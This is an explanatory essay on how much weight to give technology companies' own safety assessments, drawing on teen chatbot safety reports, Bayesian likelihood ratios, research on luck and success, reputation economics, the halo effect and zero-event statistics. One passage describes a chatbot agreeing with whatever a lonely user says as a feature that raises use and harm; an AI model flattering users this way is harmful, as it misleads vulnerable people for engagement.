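# Trusting technology companies' own judgements of safety and ethics, and what their success is evidence of

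## What it means to trust a company's own assessment

Companies that make a technology are usually the first to judge whether it is safe, and they also judge their own conduct. Such a judgement, published or not, is a *self-assessment*. Parents, regulators and customers have to decide how far to accept it. Most of them cannot repeat the work behind it, so they go by how well the company has done, whether anything has gone badly wrong so far, who works there and what the company itself reports. People in medicine, finance and aviation have long asked how much any of this is worth as evidence, and AI chatbots have made it a question for households too.

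On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched a version of its chatbot ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company's announcement, promised "stronger built-in safety protections". These included reminders to take a break, safeguards around self-harm and eating disorders, and alerts to parents in some high-risk situations. A parent reading it that week had the company's promises and the results of some tests the company had run itself.

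Seven weeks later, the Youth AI Safety Institute published an outside test. The Institute is part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, and its staff had tried more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that some protections held, such as the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed. Testers wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert came. The chatbot also missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought necessary. The Institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).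 The Institute takes some of its money from industry, including makers of products it rates, though it states that it alone controls its findings. By October, the parent had two conflicting assessments and no practical way to rerun 4,000 prompts.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. A parent can therefore trust a company that isn't trustworthy, or distrust one that is. The philosopher Onora O'Neill built her 2009 lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, around this mismatch, arguing that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed. Professional investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions and lost the money. Some parents distrusted the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella and exposed their children to measles. More trust would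 have made the first mistake worse, and less would have made the second worse, so "how can companies win more trust?" is the wrong question.

Opinion polls measure how much people trust a company, which does not help much in judging whether it is trustworthy. Trustworthiness is harder to measure because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. O'Neill mocked the advertiser's inference that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. To be trustworthy is to be honest, competent and reliable *on the matter in question*, so an outsider needs evidence of those qualities, usually only for a particular claim or promise. A parent might sensibly trust OpenAI to explain algebra but not to notice a child in crisis, so there need be no single answer to whether the company "is trustworthy".

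Reliance is weaker than trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier describes trusting someone as accepting vulnerability to their possible ill will or indifference without expecting either. The paper made the example of Kant's neighbours, who set their day by his regular habits, well known among philosophers. If Kant had slept in, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because they had never depended on his good will. Baier's example of a shopkeeper is closer to the case of a company. A customer may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves. The customer may also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least as long as this does not conflict with profit.

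Much of what people call trust in a company is reliance on its self-interest. They expect the company to take care because lawsuits and lost customers are expensive. That can be reasonable, but it gives no guidance about what the company will do when taking care costs more than not taking it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes objections to Baier's account, including that people trust strangers without supposing any good will in them, and that a swindler counts on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. In Russell Hardin's rival theory, self-interest is enough, provided that the trusted party wants to keep the relationship going and so treats the other's interests as part of its own. "Good will" is also an awkward thing to attribute to a corporation. This section doesn't need to settle the dispute, since nearly everyone in it agrees that the trusted party must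 be both able and willing to do the thing, and since a company that has its facts wrong will fail the parent who merely relies on it as surely as the parent who trusts it.

Baier also points out that anyone who takes care of something for another person has some discretion in how to do it, and this point does apply directly to self-assessment. A company that assesses itself has very wide discretion, because it picks the tests, the method, the pass mark and the results it will publish. Outside checks (disclosure, audit and accountability) narrow that discretion, so people have to take less on trust.

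### Three claims inside "the company is right"

A company that declares its product safe asks outsiders to accept that it knows the facts about the risk, that it reports them honestly, and that the risk it has decided to take is acceptable. People tend to accept or reject these claims together, even though the evidence for each is different.

Knowledge and honesty are the easier pair to separate. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks the reader to imagine sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing vehicle. Believing him seems reasonable until the listener looks up and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. He may be sincere, but he is in no position to know. A listener therefore has to ask both whether a speaker is sincere and whether he has the ability and opportunity to find out the truth, since establishing one does not establish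 the other.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a fairly detailed self-assessment that illustrates all three claims, the first of which concerns knowledge. The company estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them can shift the figures considerably. The clinicians it asked to rate the chatbot's replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. With evidence this uncertain, an honest company could easily be mistaken. The figures also describe only conversations and replies, not what happened to the users afterwards, which is what a parent would most like to know.

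Honest reporting depends on which results a company publishes and emphasizes, as well as on whether each number is accurate. The post opened with a 65 to 80 percent reduction in replies that fell short of what the company wanted. Further down, it reported that clinicians comparing the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, on difficult conversations found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired replies. The two ranges don't conflict, because they rest on different baselines and samples, but the company chose which to put first. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, complained in *Moral hazard* (DT Next, 2025) that the company had published how common signs of suicidal thinking and psychosis were among its users without the earlier figures that would show a trend. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders working from public information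 generally cannot tell whether a company has softened or withheld its bad results, so checking its honesty requires access to what it left out.

Measuring the chatbot cannot by itself settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI scored its replies against definitions of "desired behavior" that the company wrote itself, with advice from clinicians. On a deliberately hard set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model complied 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent. Whether 91 percent is good enough is a judgement, and so is the 95 percent bar that the Youth AI Safety Institute, using other tests, sets for the harms it considers gravest. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues for access on the grounds that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that shutting them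 out would be like keeping an earlier generation off the internet until 18. A reader could accept every fact in that argument and still weigh the benefits and dangers differently.

The company's plan for an erotic "adult mode" shows that people who agree on the facts can still disagree widely. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the age-checking system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12 percent of cases. Better testing could correct that figure, but deciding how many misclassified children are too many requires a judgement about the potential harm to them and the benefit to adults. OpenAI's own advisory board on well-being opposed the product unanimously, and the company put it on hold.

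### Where AI companies put their assessments

Most of what AI companies publish about risk is in two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a company's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if they appear. The company writes this policy and can change it. Adler complained in his essay that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had softened its commitments to make them easier to meet.

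A system card is a report that a company publishes with a particular model, describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI now includes its under-18 tests in its system cards, covering topics including self-harm, eating disorders and violence. System cards often cite outside findings too, as Brundage and colleagues note, so they are not always the company's work alone.

A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests AI models or reviews a company's risk claims, with or without the company's cooperation. The British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT through teen accounts, much as a family would encounter it.

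### The argument from success

Most people never open a system card, but they do know that the company behind the model is enormous. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in September 2026. People can easily infer that a careless company would not have got so far. This argument from success runs as follows.

1. The company has succeeded.
2. Success shows good judgement.
3. Good judgement in business carries over to judgement about risks to users.
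4. So the company's judgement about those risks is probably right.

Because the argument's conclusion is only probable, one successful company that misjudged a danger would not refute it. The argument also concerns only a company's judgement, so anyone who uses it to accept a published report is also assuming that the company is honest. The argument still lacks a measure of how much success should change a reasonable person's view, and probability theory has a simple one.

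### Evidence as a multiplier

Odds are another way of writing a probability. They set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, 75 percent is 3 to 1, and 20 percent is 1 to 4. To go back the other way, divide the first number by the sum of both: 3 to 1 is 3 out of 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, then takes one line:

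posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

OpenAI's 2025 post explains in a footnote why rare conversations are hard to detect, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for it may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the test flags 99 percent of the sick and 1 percent of the healthy. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 99, which is very strong evidence. But the prior odds of having the disease are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying the two gives odds of 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, so a person who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being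 ill. Counting people gives the same answer, since among a million people the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. If a patient's symptoms already make the disease as likely as not, the same positive result raises the odds of illness to 99 to 1.

An imaginary company, used here as a running example, says that its chatbot does not materially raise the risk of self-harm among teenage users. Everyone has agreed beforehand how large an increase would count as "material", so the statement is either true or false. A reader with no particular information starts by giving it a 50 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 1. All the numbers are invented for illustration, including the starting point, and nobody has shown that such statements are true half the time. The example starts at even odds only for convenience, because the reader's odds after the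 first piece of evidence then equal that evidence's likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent, and a ratio of one third gives odds of 1 to 3, or 25 percent.

A likelihood ratio of 1 gives no reason to change one's confidence in a claim, and this is where intuition most often goes wrong. For example, a company is just as likely to have a website if its statement is false as if it is true, so the website is no evidence for the statement. A fact supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

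Further evidence multiplies the odds again, provided that it adds new information. A second independent study can do this, but a second newspaper printing the same press release does not.

The argument from success therefore depends on whether companies whose statements about self-harm are true succeed much more often than companies whose statements are false. If they do, success is good evidence for the statement. If both groups succeed about equally often, a reader who started at 50 percent should stay there, however many users the company has.

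## What commercial success shows about a company's judgement

The first premise of the argument from success is that the company has succeeded. This is usually easy to check, although people mean different things by success. A company can have a billion users and no profit, or a high valuation based on what investors hope it will earn. The second premise, that success shows good judgement, is harder to support because companies also succeed through luck, timing and early advantages.

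This premise can hold even if luck affects success. If able companies succeed more often than mediocre ones, successful companies are still abler on average, and a reader who sees a company do well should think somewhat better of its managers. But in 2012 the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that this inference can fail at the very top, where extreme performance can indicate *less* ability than moderately high performance.

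### Why the biggest winner may not be the ablest

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 companies each launch five products, one after another. Half of the companies are capable and half are mediocre. Half of each group work in an ordinary market, where each product has a 70 percent chance of success if the company is capable and a 50 percent chance if it is mediocre, regardless of how its earlier products did. The rest work in a snowball market, where customers and investors follow the early winners. The first product there has the same odds as in an ordinary market, but the other four always share its result. An outsider sees only how many of each company's products succeeded.

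| Successes out of five | Able companies | Mediocre companies | Share that are able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 217 | 133 | 62% |
| 4 | 90 | 39 | 70% |
| 3 | 77 | 78 | 50% |
| 2 | 33 | 78 | 30% |
| 1 | 7 | 39 | 15% |
| 0 | 76 | 133 | 36% |

A company with four successes out of five is more likely to be capable than one with five out of five. Its one failure shows that it operates in an ordinary market, where it had to earn each success separately. Of the 350 companies with a perfect record, 300 come from the snowball market and in effect won only once. A perfect record is still evidence of ability, but its likelihood ratio is about 1.6, compared with 2.3 for four successes out of five.

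Denrell and Liu's model has more rounds and many degrees of snowballing. Each simulated player starts with a level of skill and a degree of snowballing, which is how strongly one round's result affects the next. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, described a run with five million players and 50 rounds. Average skill peaked among players with about 40 successes and was lower among those with all 50. This reversal occurs only if snowballing is stronger for some players than for others and the observer doesn't know for which.

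The same pattern seems to appear outside simulations. *A normative theory of luck* (2023), an article on learning from successful people and firms, cites Liu's analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at about 40th to 45th on average. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted follow-ups. Because a chart position is itself a market result, this is better evidence of which successes last than of who has talent. The article also cites work by Keuschnigg and colleagues in which the very highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less.

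Early success in a market leads to more success, but only up to a point. Van de Rijt and colleagues tested this by giving an early boost to some people or projects but not others, without regard to merit. National Geographic reported that on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, 70 percent of the boosted projects went on to attract more money, compared with 39 percent of the rest. Larger boosts had little more effect than small ones. A lucky start therefore helps a good deal, but it probably doesn't explain on its own how one company comes to dominate a market.

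Denrell and Liu (2021), in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, modelled a market closer to the one for free chatbots. Prices are equal, and customers choose partly by quality and partly by what other people already use. If popularity matters enough to them, a very good product with early luck ends up with more than 90 percent of the market, and a poor product with the same luck gets about 80 percent. Without early luck, the very good product gets about 15 percent and the poor one less than 10. So a product with 80 percent of the market is more likely to be poor than one with 15 percent, although the most successful products of all are good, unlike in the 2012 model. Denrell and Liu found a similar dip among action and adventure films, whose average ratings rise with ticket sales, then fall, then rise again. They didn't find it among dramas, which open in fewer cinemas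 and get less of an early push. Applying either model to a real company requires some knowledge of how its market works.

The most successful company may also be one that gambled. If one careful company reliably does well and ten reckless ones each have a one-in-five chance of doing even better, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one reckless company beats the careful one. *A normative theory of luck* traces this point to a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March. In that model, the more competitors there are, the more likely the winner is to be the firm with the most variable results, whatever its average. This is more worrying than plain luck for someone who wants to know how a company judges danger, because a company that won by taking large risks may go on taking them with its users.

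### Long survival as evidence

A company that has lasted for decades has passed many tests. Whether this makes its success better evidence than a single triumph depends on whether the tests were separate, as Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found in *When More Selection Is Worse*. They simulated 50 firms, on average half of them highly skilled. A firm's performance was its skill, either 1 or 0, plus a number for luck. In every period the worst-performing tenth left the market and new firms replaced them.

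When firms drew fresh luck in every period, the share of highly skilled firms rose steadily, as most people would expect. The researchers then had each firm keep its initial luck for life. If luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms still rose. With a long-tailed distribution, in which enormous strokes of luck are rare but not negligible, the share rose at first and then fell back close to its initial 50 percent. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

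The fall happens because the bar for survival keeps rising. If firms are equally likely to have high or low skill, and their luck is long-tailed, as Denrell and colleagues assumed, then 67 percent of firms that perform above 1 are highly skilled, compared with 63 percent of those above 2 and only 53 percent of those above 10. One point of skill helps a firm clear a low bar, but practically every firm that clears a bar of 10 has had a huge stroke of luck and hardly needed the skill. With bell-curve luck, strokes of that size almost never happen, so skill matters more as the bar rises, and the highly skilled share increases from 87 percent above 2 to 94 percent above 3.

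Some companies have succeeded with several unrelated products, under different managers and in different markets, which is something like passing a series of separate tests. Others took an early lead and have relied on it ever since, so 20 good years are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20. The second premise is therefore only roughly true. Success is usually some evidence of good business judgement, but the greatest success is not necessarily the strongest evidence.

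### From knowing what sells to knowing what harms

The third premise is that good judgement in business carries over to judgement about risks to users. People generally learn to judge well by making many guesses and finding out soon afterwards which were wrong. A chatbot company gets plenty of this practice in working out what its users like, because it can give two versions of a feature to two groups and see within days which group came back more often.

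Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each group contains 100,000 teenagers and that the new version raises the share who return from 50 to 51 percent. That makes 1,000 extra users, more than four times the difference that chance would typically produce, so the company can be confident that the new version brings more teenagers back. Suppose the new version also raises the number who seriously harm themselves from 10 to 12. Two extra cases are well within the range of chance. To detect the harm as confidently as the extra use, the company would need about 11 million teenagers in each group, and it would have to hear about every injury.

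The largest companies may have enough users for that, but they usually don't hear about the injuries. Self-harm happens away from the chatbot, perhaps months later, after the company has changed the product several times. Parents and doctors may attribute it to school, illness or a breakup, often correctly. If the family cancels the account, the company sees only a cancellation among thousands of others.

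Sales are even weaker evidence about harm to people who aren't customers. A factory that pollutes a river loses no orders from the people downstream unless they are its customers. Similarly, a teenager's family may suffer because of what a chatbot did but have no account to cancel.

Companies find out about some harms quickly. If a chatbot deletes a customer's files or writes code that crashes, the customer complains the same day. A company that has retained demanding business customers for years has probably become good at preventing such harms, so an outsider can reasonably treat its success as evidence of good judgement about them. Business experience helps with risks that resemble ordinary product defects, but much less with those that are slow, rare or hard to trace.

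Good judgement about what sells can also lead a company to harm its users. Some features might increase both use and harm, such as a chatbot's habit of agreeing with whatever a lonely user says. Managers who follow the usage figures will adopt and keep such a feature, and those who learn best from the figures will adopt it soonest.

### Reputation as a guarantee

The best case for treating success as evidence is that a successful company has a lot to lose, so it has a reason to take care. This argument doesn't assume that skill in business carries over to judgements of safety and ethics. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler gave it its standard form in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). Buyers in their model can't tell good quality from bad before they buy, but they find out afterwards and stop buying from a seller who cheated them. The seller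 can make a quick gain by charging the price of a good product and delivering a cheap one. It won't do this if the profit it expects from repeat customers is worth more than the quick gain.

Prices therefore have to stay above the cost of production, because a seller that only breaks even on each sale loses nothing when its customers leave. Heavy spending on a name and advertising acts as a bond, because the company forfeits that money if people stop trusting the name. Buyers don't have to assume that the seller is kind, only that it can work out what it would lose, so this is the reliance on self-interest that Baier's shopkeeper illustrated.

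The risk of losing its reputation keeps a company careful only if customers would discover cut corners soon enough. Suppose a company earns an extra $10 million a year because of its reputation for care and could save $40 million a year by cutting corners. If customers find out after a year, the company gains $40 million once and then loses $10 million every year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, that lost income is worth $100 million today, so the company does better to take care. If customers take three years to find out, the savings are worth $109 million and the lost income only $83 million, because it starts later, so cutting corners is more profitable even though customers eventually punish it.

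Size alone is less reassuring than it looks. A company with twice as many customers has twice as much to lose, but it also saves twice as much by cutting corners, so doubling every figure in the example doesn't change which choice is better. In Klein and Leffler's model, a seller stays honest because it makes a high profit on each sale and cheating is discovered quickly, and a company can be very large without meeting either condition.

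Success also gives a company the means to judge risks well. A rich company can hire clinicians, pay for long studies, and look for rare events among far more users than a start-up has. It is often better placed than anyone else to know what its product does. But it may not spend its money on safety. Outsiders who can see what it spends on safety research should judge it by that, since its profits then add little evidence.

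### Qualities that buyers cannot judge

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers always discover what they bought, but Michael Darby and Edi Karni had already described cases in which buyers don't, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Economists at the time distinguished qualities that a buyer can check in the shop, such as the colour of a dress, from qualities that show up in use, such as the taste of tinned fish. Darby and Karni added *credence qualities*, which a buyer cannot judge even after normal use. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. Patients recover in much the same way whether the appendix was healthy or diseased, so they can't tell from their recovery whether the operation was necessary. A surgeon who operates needlessly can therefore have many grateful patients.

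A chatbot has all three kinds of quality. Parents can check its price in advance and find out within a week whether it explains algebra well. Its effect on their child's risk of self-harm is a credence quality, because they never see how the same child would have fared without it. If the child is well, the chatbot may have helped, made no difference, or done some harm that other things outweighed. Even millions of subscription renewals by parents in this position are no evidence about self-harm, because none of these parents could tell what effect the chatbot had on it.

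An investigator who compares large numbers of users with similar non-users can measure effects that a single parent cannot. If the results become public, customers can react to them, and reputation begins to work again as Klein and Leffler described. Until somebody does such a study, high sales show that customers like what they can see of the product.

### Success in the running example

The reader who gave the imaginary company's statement about self-harm a 50 percent chance of being true now learns that the company's chatbot has been a great commercial success. Suppose that 12 percent of harmless chatbots succeed on this scale and 10 percent of harmful ones do. The harmless ones do a little better because some harms come to light and drive customers away, and because capable managers are somewhat more likely to get both the product and its safety right. The likelihood ratio is 12 divided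 by 10, or 1.2, so the odds rise from even to 1.2 to 1, and the reader's belief rises from 50 to about 55 percent.

If the feature that does the harm also keeps teenagers talking, perhaps 10 percent of harmless chatbots succeed and 12.5 percent of harmful ones do. The ratio is then 0.8, and success lowers the reader's belief that the chatbot is harmless from 50 to 44 percent. A reader who finds the two cases equally plausible ends up at 49 percent, almost where they began.

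The reasoning doesn't depend on how rare success is. If only 12 in a million harmless chatbots and 10 in a million harmful ones succeeded, the ratio would still be 1.2. Gaining a billion users is impressive whether or not the product is harmful, so it is only weak evidence that the product is harmless.

### Why the argument persuades anyway

People who admire a company rarely go through steps like these. They tend to judge its separate qualities by their general impression of it, a habit psychologists call the halo effect. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) demonstrated it in *The Halo Effect* with 118 students at the University of Michigan. Each student watched one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a marked accent. In one he was warm and respectful of his students, and in the other he was cold and distrustful. Most students who saw the warm version found his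 physical appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Their ratings of his mannerisms and accent shifted in the same direction. Another 34 students watched with the sound off and rated the two versions almost the same, so the difference wasn't simply due to how he looked in each film.

Most of the students Nisbett and Wilson asked denied that their liking for the man had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version believed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. People are therefore unlikely to notice the halo effect in their own judgements, so asking them whether a company's profits have swayed them is a poor way to find out.

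Profits can have the same effect as warmth. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, describes experiments by the psychologist Barry Staw, who told some groups they had done a task well and others they had done it badly, although all had done about equally well. Members of the groups told they had done well recalled more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change than members of the other groups. These people were describing events they had just taken part in, so even first-hand accounts of how well a company makes decisions may partly reflect how well it is doing.

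Rosenzweig's real cases include the computer maker Dell, which topped *Fortune* magazine's list of the world's most admired companies in February 2005. Two years later, as its results slumped, its founder Michael Dell removed the chief executive and took charge again. Commentators then accused Dell of complacency, reluctance to change and hubris. Rosenzweig points out that its managers had seen since the late 1990s that their lead would not last, and had moved into printers, storage and televisions to prepare. He suspects that if they had tried something bolder and failed, the press would have blamed them for abandoning what they did best.

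The network equipment maker Cisco had a similar experience. In the late 1990s the business press praised its strategy, its skill in buying other companies and its attention to customers. After the technology bubble burst, the press criticized all three, although in Rosenzweig's view Cisco had hardly changed. He argues that opinions swing like this because nobody can measure vague qualities such as leadership or culture as precisely as profit, so people infer them from profit. "Safety culture" is at least as vague, so it is easy to credit to a company that is doing well.

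More research doesn't fix this problem if all of it has the same bias. Rosenzweig's example is *In Search of Excellence*, a 1982 bestseller that drew lessons from 43 outstanding American companies, relying heavily on press accounts and interviews. Over the next five years, only a third of those companies outgrew the stock market, and of the 35 with usable data, 30 became less profitable. Luck explains part of that decline, since anyone who selects companies at their peak should expect many of them to do worse afterwards. But if the book had found the causes of excellence, fewer of the companies should have declined so quickly.

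Reputation surveys may have a halo effect too, though the evidence is more mixed. *Fortune* asks business people to rate companies on separate qualities, including management, products and responsibility to the community and the environment. Brad Brown and Susan Perry reported in 1994 that ratings in the 1991 survey were closely tied to companies' earlier financial results. Other researchers often cited this as proof that the survey measured little besides financial performance. Flanagan, O'Shaughnessy and Palmer (2011), in *Re-Assessing the Relationship between the Fortune Reputation Data and Financial Performance*, found a far weaker link in later surveys, with a good deal of the variation in reputation not explained by financial results. They also found it important to allow for differences between industries.

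Even a strong link in such surveys would not prove that the raters were wrong. Good managers may produce both high profits and good products, in which case raters who score the two alike are correct. Nisbett and Wilson made the same point about ratings of people, which is why they ran an experiment instead of collecting more correlations. The results from Staw's groups and from Nisbett and Wilson's students are therefore better evidence of a halo than the *Fortune* survey.

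People also overrate what top performers have to say. *Tips From the Top* reports studies, with 8,693 participants in all, in which adults played a game after reading advice from earlier players. Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others, but the people who received it thought it had helped more. They weren't told their advisers' scores, so the scores can't explain this. The best players gave more advice, and readers apparently mistook quantity for quality. Playing a game is very different from judging product safety, and the players were giving advice about something they were good at, while a company that discusses its product's risks is often speaking about something other than what it does well. If readers of company reports make the same mistake, a long safety document will reassure them more than a short one, regardless of what the documents contain.

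Successful people tend to make the same error about themselves. Fehr and Vollmann (2020) paired Americans in an online contest and randomly gave some an easy task and others a hard one. Those with the easy task almost always won, and the winners then overestimated the role of effort. Executives whose company has grown may sincerely believe that their judgement caused the growth, and they may bring that confidence to questions of safety on which the market has never tested them.

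### When a company fails

Dell and Cisco lost their good reputations when their results worsened, and a company's claims about safety can lose credibility in the same way. Investors once valued Character.AI, which ran an AI companion service, at more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). An observer could easily conclude that the bankruptcy exposed the company's poor judgement about safety.

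However, bankruptcy is weak evidence about harm, just as a billion-dollar valuation is. In the first version of the running example, 12 percent of harmless chatbots succeed, so 88 percent fail, compared with 90 percent of harmful ones. The ratio for failure is 88 divided by 90, or 0.98, so failure lowers belief in the company's statement only from 50 to 49 percent. If the harmful feature drives use, failure raises belief slightly, to 51 percent. Most new products fail for ordinary reasons, such as high costs or strong rivals, that also affect harmless products.

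Complete failure can also be a weaker sign of poor ability than partial failure. In the example with five launches, 36 percent of the companies with no successes are able, compared with 15 percent of those with one success, because many of the companies that failed every time had one piece of bad luck that led to further failures. *Inference from Extreme Failure in Organizations* reports a similar pattern in Formula One racing. The drivers with the worst results are not the least skilled on average, yet they are the most likely to lose their jobs, except at high-status teams. In related experiments, people could learn that failure was a poor guide to skill, but they would hire someone who had failed only if the experimenters had first primed them to feel powerful. The researchers suggest that people hesitate to act on what they know when they aren't sure that others know it too.

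The lawsuits against Character.AI could be more direct evidence than its bankruptcy of whether the product was dangerous, because they concern what happened to particular users. If the cost of the lawsuits helped to bankrupt the company, a reader who counts both the lawsuits and the bankruptcy is partly counting the same evidence twice. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a buyer won the platform at auction in early December 2026 with a bid of over $32 million, subject to a court's approval. The company said that the service would keep running but that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not go to the buyer. A parent deciding whether such a chatbot is safe would learn more from the court files than from the company's valuation, its bankruptcy or the auction price.

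## What a record without disasters shows

A company can say that many people have used its product and that, as far as it knows, none of them has come to serious harm. Some AI companies can no longer say this after the incidents of 2026, but many products still have clean records. Such a record is better evidence of safety than sales or profits because it is directly about harm. Its value depends on how many chances the harm had to occur and on whether anyone would have noticed it.

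### The rule of three

Surgeons met this problem when keyhole surgery spread and some of them began to report long series of operations without a death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a simple rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and the epidemiologist Abby Lippman-Hand. Suppose that every patient, or every user of a product, has the same probability *p* of serious harm. The chance that one of them escapes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* of them escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

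(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate of an event were higher than 3/*n*, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no events among *n* people. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the upper 95 percent limit on the rate. The approximation is good for more than about 30 people, and even for 20 it gives 15 percent, where the exact limit is 14 percent.

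Suppose the imaginary chatbot company has had 1,000 teenage users and none has come to serious harm. The upper limit on the rate of serious harm is 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 3,000 out of a million teenage users would be seriously harmed, yet the company would still have a clean record after its first 1,000 users about one time in 20.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to well-known reports on keyhole removal of the appendix or gall bladder. None mentioned a patient losing a limb or dying from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations, depending on how many operations each report covered.

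The limit is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, not the most likely one. A company with 100 unharmed users has a limit ten times as high as one with 1,000, even if its product is no more dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* therefore warns against comparing treatments by such limits. Knowledge about the product also matters. Few people would believe that a spelling checker with 1,000 unharmed users might injure 3 in 1,000, because it's hard to see how it could injure anyone. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all such information when the data contain no events, and warns that deliberately cautious limits can backfire in later decisions.

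A likelihood ratio allows for this, because the reader supplies the prior odds. Suppose that a harmful chatbot seriously injures one teenager in 10,000 and a harmless one injures none. Among 1,000 users, the harmful chatbot has a 90 percent chance of a clean record. A clean record therefore gives a ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of harmlessness, which raises a reader's confidence that the chatbot is harmless from 50 to 52 percent. Among 100,000 users, the harmful chatbot would have a clean record only about one time in 22,000, so on these figures a large company's clean record would make the same reader practically certain that its product was harmless.

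### When the assumptions fail

That argument depends, first, on the company hearing about any injuries. If it hears about only one in 100, its 100,000 users provide no more evidence than 1,000 users whom it follows closely, and the figure returns to 52 percent.

A perfect record can even be a bad sign. In the previous section's invented figures, about 10 teenagers in 100,000 seriously harmed themselves whatever the chatbot did. At that rate, a company with a million teenage users should expect about 100 such cases. If it reports none, either it hasn't heard about them or it has decided that its chatbot didn't cause any of them, in which case an outsider would want to know how it decided.

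The calculation also treats each user as a separate trial. Suppose a chatbot becomes dangerous only in unusual circumstances, such as the weeks after a celebrity's suicide, when many teenagers ask about the same thing. Everyone who uses it in a quiet month tests it under the same easy conditions. If the danger comes and goes by the month, a year without a disaster amounts to only 12 trials, however many people used the product, and the upper limit on the risk is about 22 percent a month. Counting conversations instead of people similarly overstates the evidence, since a million conversations may come from the same few thousand teenagers.

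Finally, the calculation assumes that the product and its users stay the same, which is a poor assumption for a chatbot. If a company replaces its model every three months and each version has 1,000 new teenage users, then after three years and 12 versions it can point to 12,000 unharmed users, for an upper limit of 1 in 4,000. But if the versions differ in ways that matter, only the latest 1,000 users provide much evidence about the current one, and the limit is still 3 in 1,000. Versions do differ, as when OpenAI's new model did much better than the one before it on the company's hard conversations about self-harm. A later change could make a model worse by as much. Earlier versions still provide some evidence if the company can show which parts it left unchanged.

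### Judging decisions by how they turned out

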